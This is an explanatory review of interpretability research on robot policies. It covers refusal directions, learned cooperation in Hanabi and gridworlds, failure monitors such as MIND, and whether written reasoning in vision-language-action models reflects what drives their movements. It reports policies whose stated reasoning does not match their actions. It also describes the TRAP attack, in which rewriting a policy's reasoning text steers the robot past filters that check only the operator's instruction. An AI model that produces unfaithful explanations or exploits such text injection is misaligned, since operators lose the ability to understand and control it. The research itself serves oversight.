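No study appears to have located an internal signal for refusal in a robot policy, but such a study could follow earlier work on language models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimated one direction in activation space for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more requests they would otherwise have answered, and the reason they gave depended partly on which direction was added. The size of the effect varied considerably between model families.

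Even in models that can decline in words, a refusal signal may not mean what its name suggests. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that their refusals depend on the instructions and learned habits of response, as well as on missing evidence in the picture. The paper cautions against reading its refusal direction as a general representation of visual uncertainty.

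In the closest study on robots, Karne and Balaji trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless instructions. The probes were almost perfect on the language and vision-language models behind π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, but less accurate on the finished robot policies. A baseline that only counted words did nearly as well as the best probes, so some of what they detected may be vocabulary. The policies may also still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. π0.5 carried out the harmful requests, so whatever the probe detected did not stop the robot.

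Jang and colleagues go further and state that no part of the policies computes whether a requested task is feasible. Their experiments measured only behaviour, which can't establish that. A policy could compute whether a task is feasible and still start every time, if the result didn't affect its movements.

Developers can also build in a signal for refusal. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds a special token with which the model rejects defective instructions, and *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) trains on spoken rejections that another model wrote. An operator can see that such a robot has declined, but can't tell from the token what led to it. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation policy had an extra output for reporting that an object was not in the room. With simple imitation training, the policy could give up before it had explored enough to know whether the object was there.

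The refusal-trained policies from the matched-scene benchmark would be a good place to look for a learned refusal signal, because they can do the task but reliably don't in the unsafe scenes. Researchers could compare a policy's activations in the safe and unsafe scenes, estimate a direction from the difference, and add it to the activations while the robot does a safe task. If this made the arm withdraw on many different tasks, and adding random directions of the same size did not, the direction would be a candidate refusal signal. To find out whether it represented danger, they would still have to check whether it was active in dangerous scenes unlike any in the training data.

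## Why learned cooperation leaves no readable reason

Suppose two robots need a part from the next room, but the door opens only while someone presses a button on the wall. One robot has to hold the button while the other fetches the part. If the robots learned this by trial and error, an operator can't fully explain why the first one is standing at the button by examining its policy alone. Pressing the button is useful only if the other robot goes through the door, and that depends on the other robot's policy.

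### One reward for two robots

Most research on learned cooperation uses reinforcement learning, in which agents try out actions and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A cooperating team usually shares one reward. For robots A and B, training tries to

maximise over π_A and π_B: E [ Σ_t γᵗ · R(s_t, a_A, a_B) ]

where s_t is the state of the scene at step t, a_A and a_B are the two robots' actions, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. R could be 1 when the part arrives and 0 at every other step. Both robots then receive the same 1, whichever of them held the button.

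What A learns about the button depends on what B does. If B goes through the open door with probability q, pressing earns A an expected reward of q (ignoring the discount), and anything else earns it nothing. Early in training q may be 0.02, so pressing brings almost no reward. Once q has risen to 0.9, training strongly reinforces pressing. A ends up with a tendency to press, but its parameters need not contain any record of q.

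Each robot also acts on its own observations. A may be facing the wall and unable to see the door when it presses. It could be pressing because it saw B head toward the door a few seconds ago, or because pressing at about this point in the episode had always worked. Both habits would have earned the same reward. Someone could tell them apart by holding B back and checking whether A still presses.

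*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated teams trained on a task much like this one. Two agents moved around a grid with coloured doors, which opened while an agent stood on a button of the same colour. Each agent had its own task, such as reaching token 6 and then token 8, and the team was rewarded only when both tasks were complete. With this reward alone, the teams got stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers added a bonus for each agent that finished its own task.

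The agents learned to press buttons for each other and to hold doors open. In one episode, an agent with no task of its own stood on a button that opened a door, which let its partner finish by reaching one token instead of two. The helper's only incentive was the team reward. It may well have opened the door because its partner needed to get through, since every agent could see the whole grid and everyone's tasks. But Yalcinkaya and colleagues inferred the helping from watching episodes. To test the explanation, they could give the partner a task on its own side of the door and see whether the helper leaves the button alone.

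### A hint with two meanings

The shared reward also leaves open which robot should do what. One training run might produce a pair in which the left robot always holds the button, and a second run a pair in which the right robot does. Both pairs are perfect until someone mixes them:

| Left robot | Right robot | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Run 1 | left holds, right passes | 1 |
| Run 2 | Run 2 | right holds, left passes | 1 |
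| Run 1 | Run 2 | both go to the button | 0 |
| Run 2 | Run 1 | both wait at the door | 0 |

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of five colours, each colour in ascending order, for at most 25 points. They have a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. Under the rules, a hint of "blue" only identifies the blue cards, but agents that train together can attach any further meaning to it.

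The team trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. The basic method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), in which an agent learns by playing with itself. Each pair of agents played 10,000 games. The table gives average scores:

| Training method | With its own partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
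| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD and both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with their own partners and almost always failed with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Nobody could have found out what the hint meant by studying only the agent that gave it. (The internal values of separately trained networks differ too, but here even the visible signals did.)

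### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a method that prevents agents from relying on choices that another team could just as well have made differently. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. But a stranger can't know which one they chose, so the expected reward with a stranger is 1/9, or about 0.11. Two strangers can both identify the tenth lever because its reward is unique, so they can both choose it and earn 0.9.

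The method turns this into a training objective:

maximise over π: E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Swapping Hanabi's five colours doesn't change the rules, so there are 120 such relabellings. In every game, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. A convention such as "blue means discard" then fails in training, because the partner sees a different colour.

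The conventions that remain have to depend on features of the situation. In the door example, "the left robot holds the button" would fail if training swapped left and right at random, while "whichever robot is nearer holds it" would still work. The second convention is also easier to explain to a person. In Hanabi, however, relabelling the colours removes only the conventions that distinguish between them. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes another that nearly always hinted the number of a playable card. A partner that takes "3" to mean only that the card is a 3 would not know to play it.

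The table also suggests a remedy besides Other-Play. In the card-prediction variant, agents also learn to predict whether each of their cards is playable, and this alone improved scores with strangers slightly more than Other-Play did.

Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the best agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 percent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so being compatible with other agents of the same kind evidently didn't make its hints clear to people.

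Later work has further reduced the dependence on conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 points with their own partners but 17.36 with separately trained ones. Agents from the first level of its method, which use no conventions, fell only from 20.52 to 20.41. They scored about 3.5 points lower than Other-Play agents when playing with their own partners, but a stranger can follow their hints. With a bot trained to imitate human players, though, their advantage over Other-Play was less than one point.

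These comparisons mostly use agents from the same software that differ only in their random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether Other-Play agents still cooperate when the software differs. They built 22 versions for Yokai, a memory-based card game, discarded the 11 whose agents played poorly even with their own partners, and paired agents from the rest. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The similar scores are encouraging, but one team made all the versions by changing settings such as the type of memory network or the learning-rate schedule. Two companies building robots independently would probably produce software that differs in more than these settings.

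### Measuring one agent's effect on another

Even with a familiar partner, we may want to know how much each robot contributed. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which gives each team member the average of what it adds to the payoff over all the orders in which the members could join. In the door example, the payoff is 0 for either robot alone and 1 for the two together. Each robot adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so each gets a share of ½. This split is fair, but it would be the same whichever robot held the button.

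Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to measure how one agent's action changes what its teammates are inclined to do. Their Intended Cooperation Values (ICVs) need only the agents' policies and no reward. The method treats simultaneous actions as if the agents had moved one after another. After each agent's move, it recomputes the action probabilities of those that have not moved yet. The main version measures how certain a teammate is about its next action:

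certainty = log₂(number of actions) − H

H is the entropy of the teammate's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. An agent's ICV is the average change its move causes in its teammates' certainty, taken over the possible orders and the steps of the episode.

Suppose robot B can go forward, wait, turn left or turn right, and A steps onto the button:

| | Forward | Wait | Left | Right | H | Certainty |
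|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's move | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| After A's move | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Two robots can move in two orders, but if B moves first, A has nobody left to influence. The method leaves that order out, so the other order gets a weight of 1/(2! − 1!) = 1. A's value for this step is 0.64. If the episode has ten steps and A has no effect in the other nine, A's ICV is 0.064.

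A would get the same 0.64 if it had blocked the doorway and raised B's probability of waiting to 0.70. The measure records that B became more certain, regardless of which action B became certain about. Selmonaj and colleagues found this in Tag, a simulated game in which predators chase prey. As predators approached, the prey became more certain of what to do, presumably because they had to flee, while their prospects got worse. The team added a second version of the measure for cases in which the preferred action changes but the certainty does not. It measures whether two agents would act alike in each other's position. The button and the doorway call for different actions, but this version could still register agreement if A would go through the door in B's position.

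The calculation also doesn't measure intention, despite the word "intended". A robot that rolls onto the button by accident gets the same value as one that goes there to help. If B can't see the door or the button, its probabilities don't change and A gets no credit, even though B couldn't have passed without A. Selmonaj and colleagues assume that all agents see everything and acknowledge that the values may be less accurate otherwise.

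The method was tested on Tag, a foraging game and simulated football, and its values were checked against the agents' value functions, which are estimates of future reward learned in training. In the foraging game, several agents have to surround an apple and load it at the same moment. When one agent moved into place below the apple, its teammates became more certain and their estimated rewards rose. In football, the two measures agreed less closely. Teammates made the striker more certain just before one goal, but over 50 games no group of players had a noticeable average effect on the certainty or estimated reward of the player with the ball.

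This comparison shows that two calculations often agree, but it doesn't test whether the team would have done worse without the action that received the credit. To test that, the researchers would have to prevent the agent from moving below the apple, replay the episode and see whether its teammates still gathered there.

### Building concepts into the agents

Other researchers change the network so that cooperative decisions depend on a small set of quantities a person can inspect. They borrow the concept bottleneck, a design in which a model first estimates concepts and then computes its output from them. If the model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and watch the output change.

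CMQ, which Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025) present in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, puts 16 concepts into the part of the system that assigns credit during training. Each agent i has a value Qᵢ for every action it could take. A mixing network combines these into an estimate of the team's future reward, and the error of this estimate trains all the agents. For each concept k, CMQ computes a probability pₖ that the concept is active, along with two versions of the team value, one for an active concept and one for an inactive one:

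Q̂ₖ = pₖ · Qₖ⁺ + (1 − pₖ) · Qₖ⁻

Q_team = Σₖ αₖ · Q̂ₖ + f(s)

The weights αₖ and the offset f(s) depend on the state of the game. If Qₖ⁺ is 8, Qₖ⁻ is 2 and pₖ is 0.1, then Q̂ₖ is 2.6. An expert who knows that the concept is active can set pₖ to 1, which raises Q̂ₖ to 8.

During play, however, this correction would not change what any agent does. Each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ, and Qᵢ doesn't depend on the concepts. The mixing network must also ensure that the best joint action always consists of each agent's own best action, whatever the value of pₖ. The concepts can help explain how credit was divided in training, but not why an agent chose an action during play.

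It is also unclear what the concepts stand for. The training loss contains only the error in the team value, and no term ties a concept to a human label. Ge and colleagues tested CMQ on the foraging game and on small battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game. They report that it won nearly 20 percent more often than earlier methods on the hardest maps. As evidence that the concepts are interpretable, they show one randomly chosen concept over an episode. An agent's contribution was high while it was probably under attack, and strongly negative once it was eliminated. They describe how to intervene on a concept but report no results from doing so.

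ELV, the method in *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), puts the concepts inside each agent, where they can affect its actions. An agent summarises its own history as a set of concepts, each a blend of an active and an inactive vector as in CMQ. A second network compresses the concepts of all agents into a shared context z, and training requires that the full state of the game can be reconstructed from z. The value of an action is then

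Qᵢ = w · Σₖ (αₖ + βₖ) · cₖ + b

where cₖ is the vector for concept k, w and b are learned, αₖ measures how relevant the concept is to the shared context, and βₖ how strongly it interacts with the other agents' concepts. Both weights depend on the partners. If A has a concept for "standing at the button", its weight in A's decision can change because of something that only B has seen. This is a fairly honest picture of cooperation, but it means that an operator has to read both robots' concepts to explain what one of them did.

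Sun and colleagues name the concepts after training. They measure how much a small change in each concept alters the reconstruction of each part of the agent's observation, such as one enemy's state. Then they match every part to one concept so that the total effect is as large as possible. These names describe what can be reconstructed from each concept, which may differ from what the agent uses it for. The matching also assigns every part of the observation to one concept, even when several fit about equally well.

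The method did well on foraging and on two StarCraft benchmarks. In one battle, a concept associated with a particular enemy became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack. Later, one agent chased an enemy while another supported it from a distance, and the supporting agent's dependence on the first rose to 0.541. With two teammates, an even split is 0.5, so this small shift is weak support for an explanation of what the agents did.

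Sun and colleagues also removed whole components, such as the interaction weights, and found that performance dropped on some maps. This shows that the components help, but not that a concept has the right name. A more direct test, which their main experiments don't include, would be to switch off the concept for that enemy during the counter-attack and check whether the agents choose another target. Unlike in CMQ, switching off the concept could change the agents' actions.

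### Inspecting the agents as they are

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against relying on special designs of this kind. They think interpretable architectures are too rigid for large teams, often reduce performance and can miss behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. They recommend examining ordinary trained agents with tools researchers already use on language models, including probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and activation patching. These tools also work on existing agents that nobody wants to retrain.

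They suggest that researchers could group agents with similar internal activity to find which ones play the same role. To decode a learned signal, researchers could compare the activations it produces in different receivers, then change the signal and see how the receivers respond. Researchers could also steer agents towards more cooperative behaviour, or send them to different sites so that they don't all collect the same resource.

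The argument about performance is now weaker because CMQ and ELV did at least as well as ordinary methods on most of the games tested. The argument about existing agents still holds. But *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability* contains no experiments, and Poupart and colleagues themselves list serious problems. There is no known correct explanation to compare against, some methods produce convincing illusions, and causal effects are hard to separate.

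The last problem is worse in a team. If researchers steer A away from the button, B may turn back from the closed door, which may change what A does next. To isolate A's reason, they could record A's activations while B is waiting at the door and inject them into an episode where B is elsewhere. If A still goes to the button, the injected activations carried whatever made it press. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with a partner from another training run, because the same activations could lead to a successful pass with one partner and to two robots at the button with the other.

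All the experiments in this section ran in games or simulation. The only human partners were the 20 Hanabi players, who played through a computer interface. Yalcinkaya and colleagues leave continuous movement and real robots to future work. Some of the methods would need changes before they could work on real robots. To compute an ICV, for example, researchers need B's action probabilities at a moment when A has moved and B has not. In a game whose state is a list of positions, software can construct this moment from two recorded states. A robot that acts on camera images would need a picture of a scene that never existed. A policy such as π0.5, which refines noise into a continuous movement, also doesn't provide a short list of action probabilities for calculating the entropy.

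## Robots that report their reasons in words

When Briggs and Scheutz's robot explained why it would not walk, its software looked up a stored record of a failure and turned it into a sentence. A learned policy keeps no such record, so researchers have to get an explanation another way. They can record the policy's internal features during an attempt and have a language model describe them, or train the policy to write down its next step before it moves. Either method gives the operator fluent English that can be wrong about what caused the arm to move.

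### A failure score with named parts

MIND, the system in which Ahmed and colleagues named features by a fixed rule, also monitors those features while the robot works. For each named feature it keeps five numbers at every step. The first is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. Three more give the share of recent frames in which it was active, over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames. The fifth measures how often it has switched on or off in the last 16. If z is the list of all these numbers, the monitor's score is

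s = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ · zⱼ

The weights w come from logistic regression on recorded episodes. All frames of successful episodes count as normal. In a failed episode, only the frames after the failure began count as failing. The team dates the start of the failure to the earlier of two points, the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which 90 percent of successful episodes had reached a stage that the failed one never reached. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5 percent of successful training episodes would exceed it, and the score must stay above it for three frames in a row to trigger the alarm.

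Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the average score of successful frames, s̄, splits exactly into parts:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ · (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here z̄ⱼ is the average of the same number over successful frames. Adding up the terms of all features named for the same concept gives that concept's contribution to the alarm.

Suppose the gripper closes just short of a bowl, and a simplified monitor uses only the 16-frame share for three concepts:

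| Concept | Usual share | Share now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripper closing next | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | +2.0 |
| bowl grasped | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | +1.5 |
| gripper near bowl | 0.4 | 0 | −2 | +0.8 |

The contributions add up to 4.3. If an average successful frame scores −3, this frame scores 1.3, which would exceed a threshold of 0. Ahmed and colleagues would report this as an early closure decision, because the policy decided to close the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. If the policy had instead misjudged the bowl's position, the "gripper near bowl" feature should have been active while the gripper was still too far away.

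The weighted sum alone doesn't contain this diagnosis, because it adds one term for closing and another for not being near the bowl, regardless of which came first. The order comes from a separate list of the steps at which each concept was active. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives this list along with the instruction, the alarm step, the largest contributions and what a successful episode would show by that point, but not the video. It writes a short note using only the concepts on the list.

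Real alarms can be harder to interpret. In one OpenVLA failure, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30 percent of the evidence and a forward movement 13 percent. The largest share, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which tells an operator only that something was unusual. The note listed five decisions to close the gripper and a "lifted" feature that was active from step 60 to step 79. Yet no feature for a grasped bowl was ever active. A robot can hardly lift a bowl it has not grasped, so probably either the "lifted" feature was active when it shouldn't have been or a grasped-bowl feature was inactive when it should have been active.

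### How well the monitor detects failures

Researchers usually score failure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND reached 0.991, and the same kind of monitor using the full activations reached 0.988. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, which make 6,776 pairs. MIND put about 61 pairs in the wrong order and the other monitor about 81, a difference well within the margin of error.

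Restricting the monitor to named features did not make it worse at detecting failures. At the chosen thresholds, it caught 99 percent of failures with the named features and 95 percent with the full activations. With the named features, it also raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful episodes instead of 6, and typically responded 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. However, the 0.991 score comes from a tree-based version of the monitor, and the exact split into contributions holds only for the linear version. On OpenVLA, where the main monitor is linear, the named features scored 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 on three LIBERO suites, almost the same as the full activations.

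A monitor could also score well just by measuring time, because failed attempts take longer. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt outlasts 95 percent of the successful ones. The rule typically responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the named features typically responded within 10 to 28 steps.

Detection was much worse on a physical arm. The main monitor scored 0.70 when the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 0.60 when it had to stack cups. Both margins of error included 0.5. The team blames the recordings, because the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, and only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in failed attempts showed the failure. A shortage of attempts doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the OpenVLA monitor's median score stayed at 0.86 or higher when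 the team cut its training data to as few attempts as the physical robot had. One variant caught 8 of 11 stove failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. It was the best of several variants the team had fixed in advance, so it would probably do a little worse in a new test.

### Why an accurate note can miss the cause

On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the monitor's record. It identified the type of failure far less often. The table compares it with a fixed rule that reads the same record:

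| Failures | Language model correct | Fixed rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| π0.5, real stove task | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In total, the model was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and the rule for 16. The prompt included the rule's answer, and the model kept it in 41 of the 48 cases, so it mostly put the rule's diagnosis into words. On the real stove, the model was right in 3 of 8 cases when given a shortened record with one feature per concept, but only once when given the full record.

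A note that matches the record shows only that the language model read the record correctly. In some stove attempts, features for holding the lid were briefly active although the hand never grasped it. A note that the robot held the lid and failed to place it would match the record but describe a failure that didn't happen.

Inactive features are harder to interpret than active ones. A named feature can miss most cases of its concept, so the policy may represent the concept in some other way while the feature is inactive. On the physical robot, linear probes found every concept on the team's list, including many for which no feature had a lasting name. Yet when a concept's features are inactive, MIND reports that the policy did not represent the concept, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

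Even a correct failure type would not establish why the robot failed. The simulator can check whether the robot grasped the bowl, but not whether it missed because of a premature decision to close the gripper or a wrong estimate of distance. To find out, researchers could restart a failed OpenVLA episode, hold the closing feature at zero until the gripper is over the bowl, and see whether the grasp succeeds. Ahmed and colleagues forced features on to test whether they were named correctly, but did not test whether changing the feature blamed for a failure would have prevented it.

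### Other signals from inside the policy

Most other failure monitors give a score without a diagnosis. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes two of them. SAFE computes a single score from a VLA's internal features and can be tested on new tasks. FAIL-Detect uses uncertainty signals and needs no examples of failure.

Mahato and Ren's own experiment shows how a failure detector can have a high AUROC and still be a nuisance alarm. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut success on five long LIBERO tasks from 57 to 17 percent. They trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed episodes, the probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the predicted action varied under small changes to the image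 did no better than chance. However, the probe's training and test episodes shared tasks, starting states and a random seed, and its AUROC fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead of covering it.

The probe still issued 3.32 warnings per episode when the image was unaltered. The team had set the threshold at a level that 5 percent of steps in ordinary episodes exceed, or about 15 steps in an episode of 300. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed 43 of 100 episodes with an unaltered image.

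Some signals at least indicate which part of the computation is going wrong. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on the action expert of π0.5. The confidence of the movement-direction probe was the strongest sign of failure, and the gripper probes were weaker signs. An operator could learn from this that the policy had no clear direction, but not why.

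*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture* (Lu, Scheutz and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes to find symbolic states in OpenVLA and passes them to a cognitive architecture, a program that stores facts and reasons with them. If a probe detects On(bowl, plate), the program can store that statement as a fact and give it as the reason for ending the task.

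That explanation would be faithful for any decision the program makes, because the program uses the stored fact. That wouldn't make it faithful for OpenVLA's movements, which may not depend on what the probe reads. Someone could test whether they do by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the arm behaves as if the bowl had moved.

### Policies that write before they act

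Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought in 2024. They trained a VLA to reason step by step in text and then choose its action with that text as part of its input. Later policies work in a similar way. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes one, DeepThinkVLA, which writes a few sentences about the scene and the next motion, outputs ten actions, then takes in a new observation and writes new text. When told to turn on the stove, it writes where the stove and its knob are, that the arm is close, and that it should turn the knob.

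*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the idea at two levels. A planning model splits a request, such as packing a suitcase for London, into instructions, and a VLA carries them out. Before acting, the VLA can also write down its next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and the movement involved, such as moving the left arm forward. Turning this text on clearly improved progress on tasks with several steps. The paper also says that the text makes the robot more interpretable and increases trust and safety, but the evidence it gives for this is qualitative.

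Google DeepMind has since announced two successors, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page still lists one model for detailed planning and another that converts vision and language into motor control.

The argument for this approach is that a policy writes its text before the movement and the text feeds into it, whereas a note from MIND describes activity that has already happened. A person can therefore read the plan in time to stop the arm or rewrite the plan. Trinh and colleagues report that when Zawalski and colleagues had people correct the text once per attempt, success on their hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 percent. Trinh and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that if a language model can't solve a problem without writing out its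 reasoning, the steps it depends on have to appear in the text.

Robot policies may often fall short of that condition. In simplified notation from Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a policy that writes text z and then takes action a in response to observation o has the probability

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The second factor contains o as well as z, so the policy can choose its action from the image and ignore the text. A robot that sees a bowl might write "pick up the bowl" and then pick it up. The text would match the action every time, even though it had no effect on the arm. If the image could affect the action only through the text, the second factor would be π(a | z), and changing the text would always change the action accordingly.

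*ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports that writing the full reasoning slows the robot down, so it trains the policy with some of the reasoning left out, which lets the robot skip it. A policy that can act without its text must have another way to get from the image to the movement. Other developers replace the text with predicted images or internal vectors, and *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several policies that plan in such vectors. Trinh and colleagues point out that a person can read and rewrite only the text.

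### Changing the text

In an early test, *Fast ECoT* (2025) made a policy output an action after only some of its reasoning steps and measured how far it differed from the action after all of them. A large difference would mean that the missing steps mattered. The difference was notably small when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, which suggests that it could choose much the same action without any text. *Fast ECoT* says this is likely because the policy was built from OpenVLA, which already acted without reasoning. Cutting the text off in the middle also gives the policy an unusual input, so a large difference at a later step may be partly due to that input rather than the missing reasoning.

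Trinh and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. They replaced object names in the instruction, in the policy's text or in both, and ran 600 episodes per condition:

| Instruction | Policy's text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
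| Wrong object | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

In the last condition, only the inserted text still identified the original task. Success was 47.8 points higher than in the row above, and it rose in all ten tasks, by 10 to 86.7 points, so the text must have influenced the movement. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below.

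Inserting the correct text also removed the wrong text, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the correct text itself. Another run with the wrong instruction and no text would separate the two effects. The insertion also duplicated the markers around the text, and the team checked the effect of that duplication on only one action.

The second row matters most to someone who reads the text as an explanation, because in 76.5 percent of those episodes the robot did the task it had been told to do although the text named a different object. An operator who trusted the text would have expected the wrong action. The figure may understate the text's influence, since most of the substituted names belonged to objects that weren't in the scene, and the robot couldn't have fetched them. The team watched five of these episodes, all from one task. Three succeeded, and in the other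 two the robot went for the object named in the altered text.

In the other suites, the same change to the text lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. As in the experiments with changed instructions, the scene in these suites largely determines the task, so a true sentence about the chosen object may still have had little influence on the choice.

In DeepThinkVLA, the object's name also seems to matter more than the reasoning around it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises tests in which the robot's movements responded to object names but not to the order of the steps, words for locations or whether the text was coherent. The sentence saying that the knob is on the right may therefore have no effect on whether the arm moves right.

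Another policy, GraspVLA, followed its text almost completely. Trinh and colleagues report that when an attack study called TRAP gave GraspVLA text that belonged to a different instruction, the robot did the task in the text in 94.2 percent of trials and never the one in the instruction. GraspVLA's text is therefore a much better guide to its behaviour. But an attacker who can rewrite the text can easily control the robot without access to the instruction or the camera, and filters that check only the operator's instruction would miss the change.

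### Text that is effective but wrong

Researchers have studied the same problem in more detail in driving policies. Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance. On 200 scenes, they compared two versions of the driving policy Alpamayo, one trained on demonstrations and the other trained further by reinforcement learning. The second version's predicted path was often better than the first's, even when an annotator found its text unchanged or worse.

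This shows that driving can improve without better text, but the text may still have affected the driving. Further training could have taught the policy to turn the same sentence into a more accurate path. Foutter and colleagues tested for a cause directly by editing the images. If a car reports a fallen tree as its reason for changing lanes, it should go straight once the tree is removed from the image.

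Foutter and colleagues also trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether a policy's text fits the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the movement fits the text. A policy rewarded for passing these checks was 1.6 times as responsive to unusual edited scenes as an existing policy. But they acknowledge that even perfect consistency doesn't prove that the policy uses its text to choose its movements.

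Text can also cause a movement while being wrong about the road. In an example from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the text specified a lane change that the scene didn't allow, and the policy followed it. "The car swerved because it had planned a lane change" would be a faithful explanation of this error. To address the problem, the paper uses a weight that controls how much the text influences the path. Reducing the weight limits the damage from wrong text but also makes the text a poorer explanation of what the car does.

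Developers can instead force the movement to agree with the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between what a policy writes and what its actions bring about. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action*, the method in *Do What You Say* keeps the written plan fixed and selects, from several candidate movements, one that follows it. The plan then affects which movement is selected, even if the policy ignored it when generating the candidates. The plan itself may still be bad. *When Reasoning Helps Action* addresses this problem by predicting, from the camera image and the first part of the text, whether the reasoning will turn out to be correct, and by steering the rest of the reasoning before the robot moves.

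Neither MIND nor written reasoning has yet explained why a gripper closes short of a bowl. A policy that writes text might produce "the gripper is at the bowl, close it", which would suggest a wrong estimate of position. Researchers could change the sentence to "the gripper is still five centimetres away" and see whether the gripper stays open. If it closed anyway, as DeepThinkVLA's insensitivity to location words suggests it might, they would have to look for the cause in the activations. If a feature for "gripper near bowl" was inactive when the text placed the gripper there, they would at least have reason to doubt the text.
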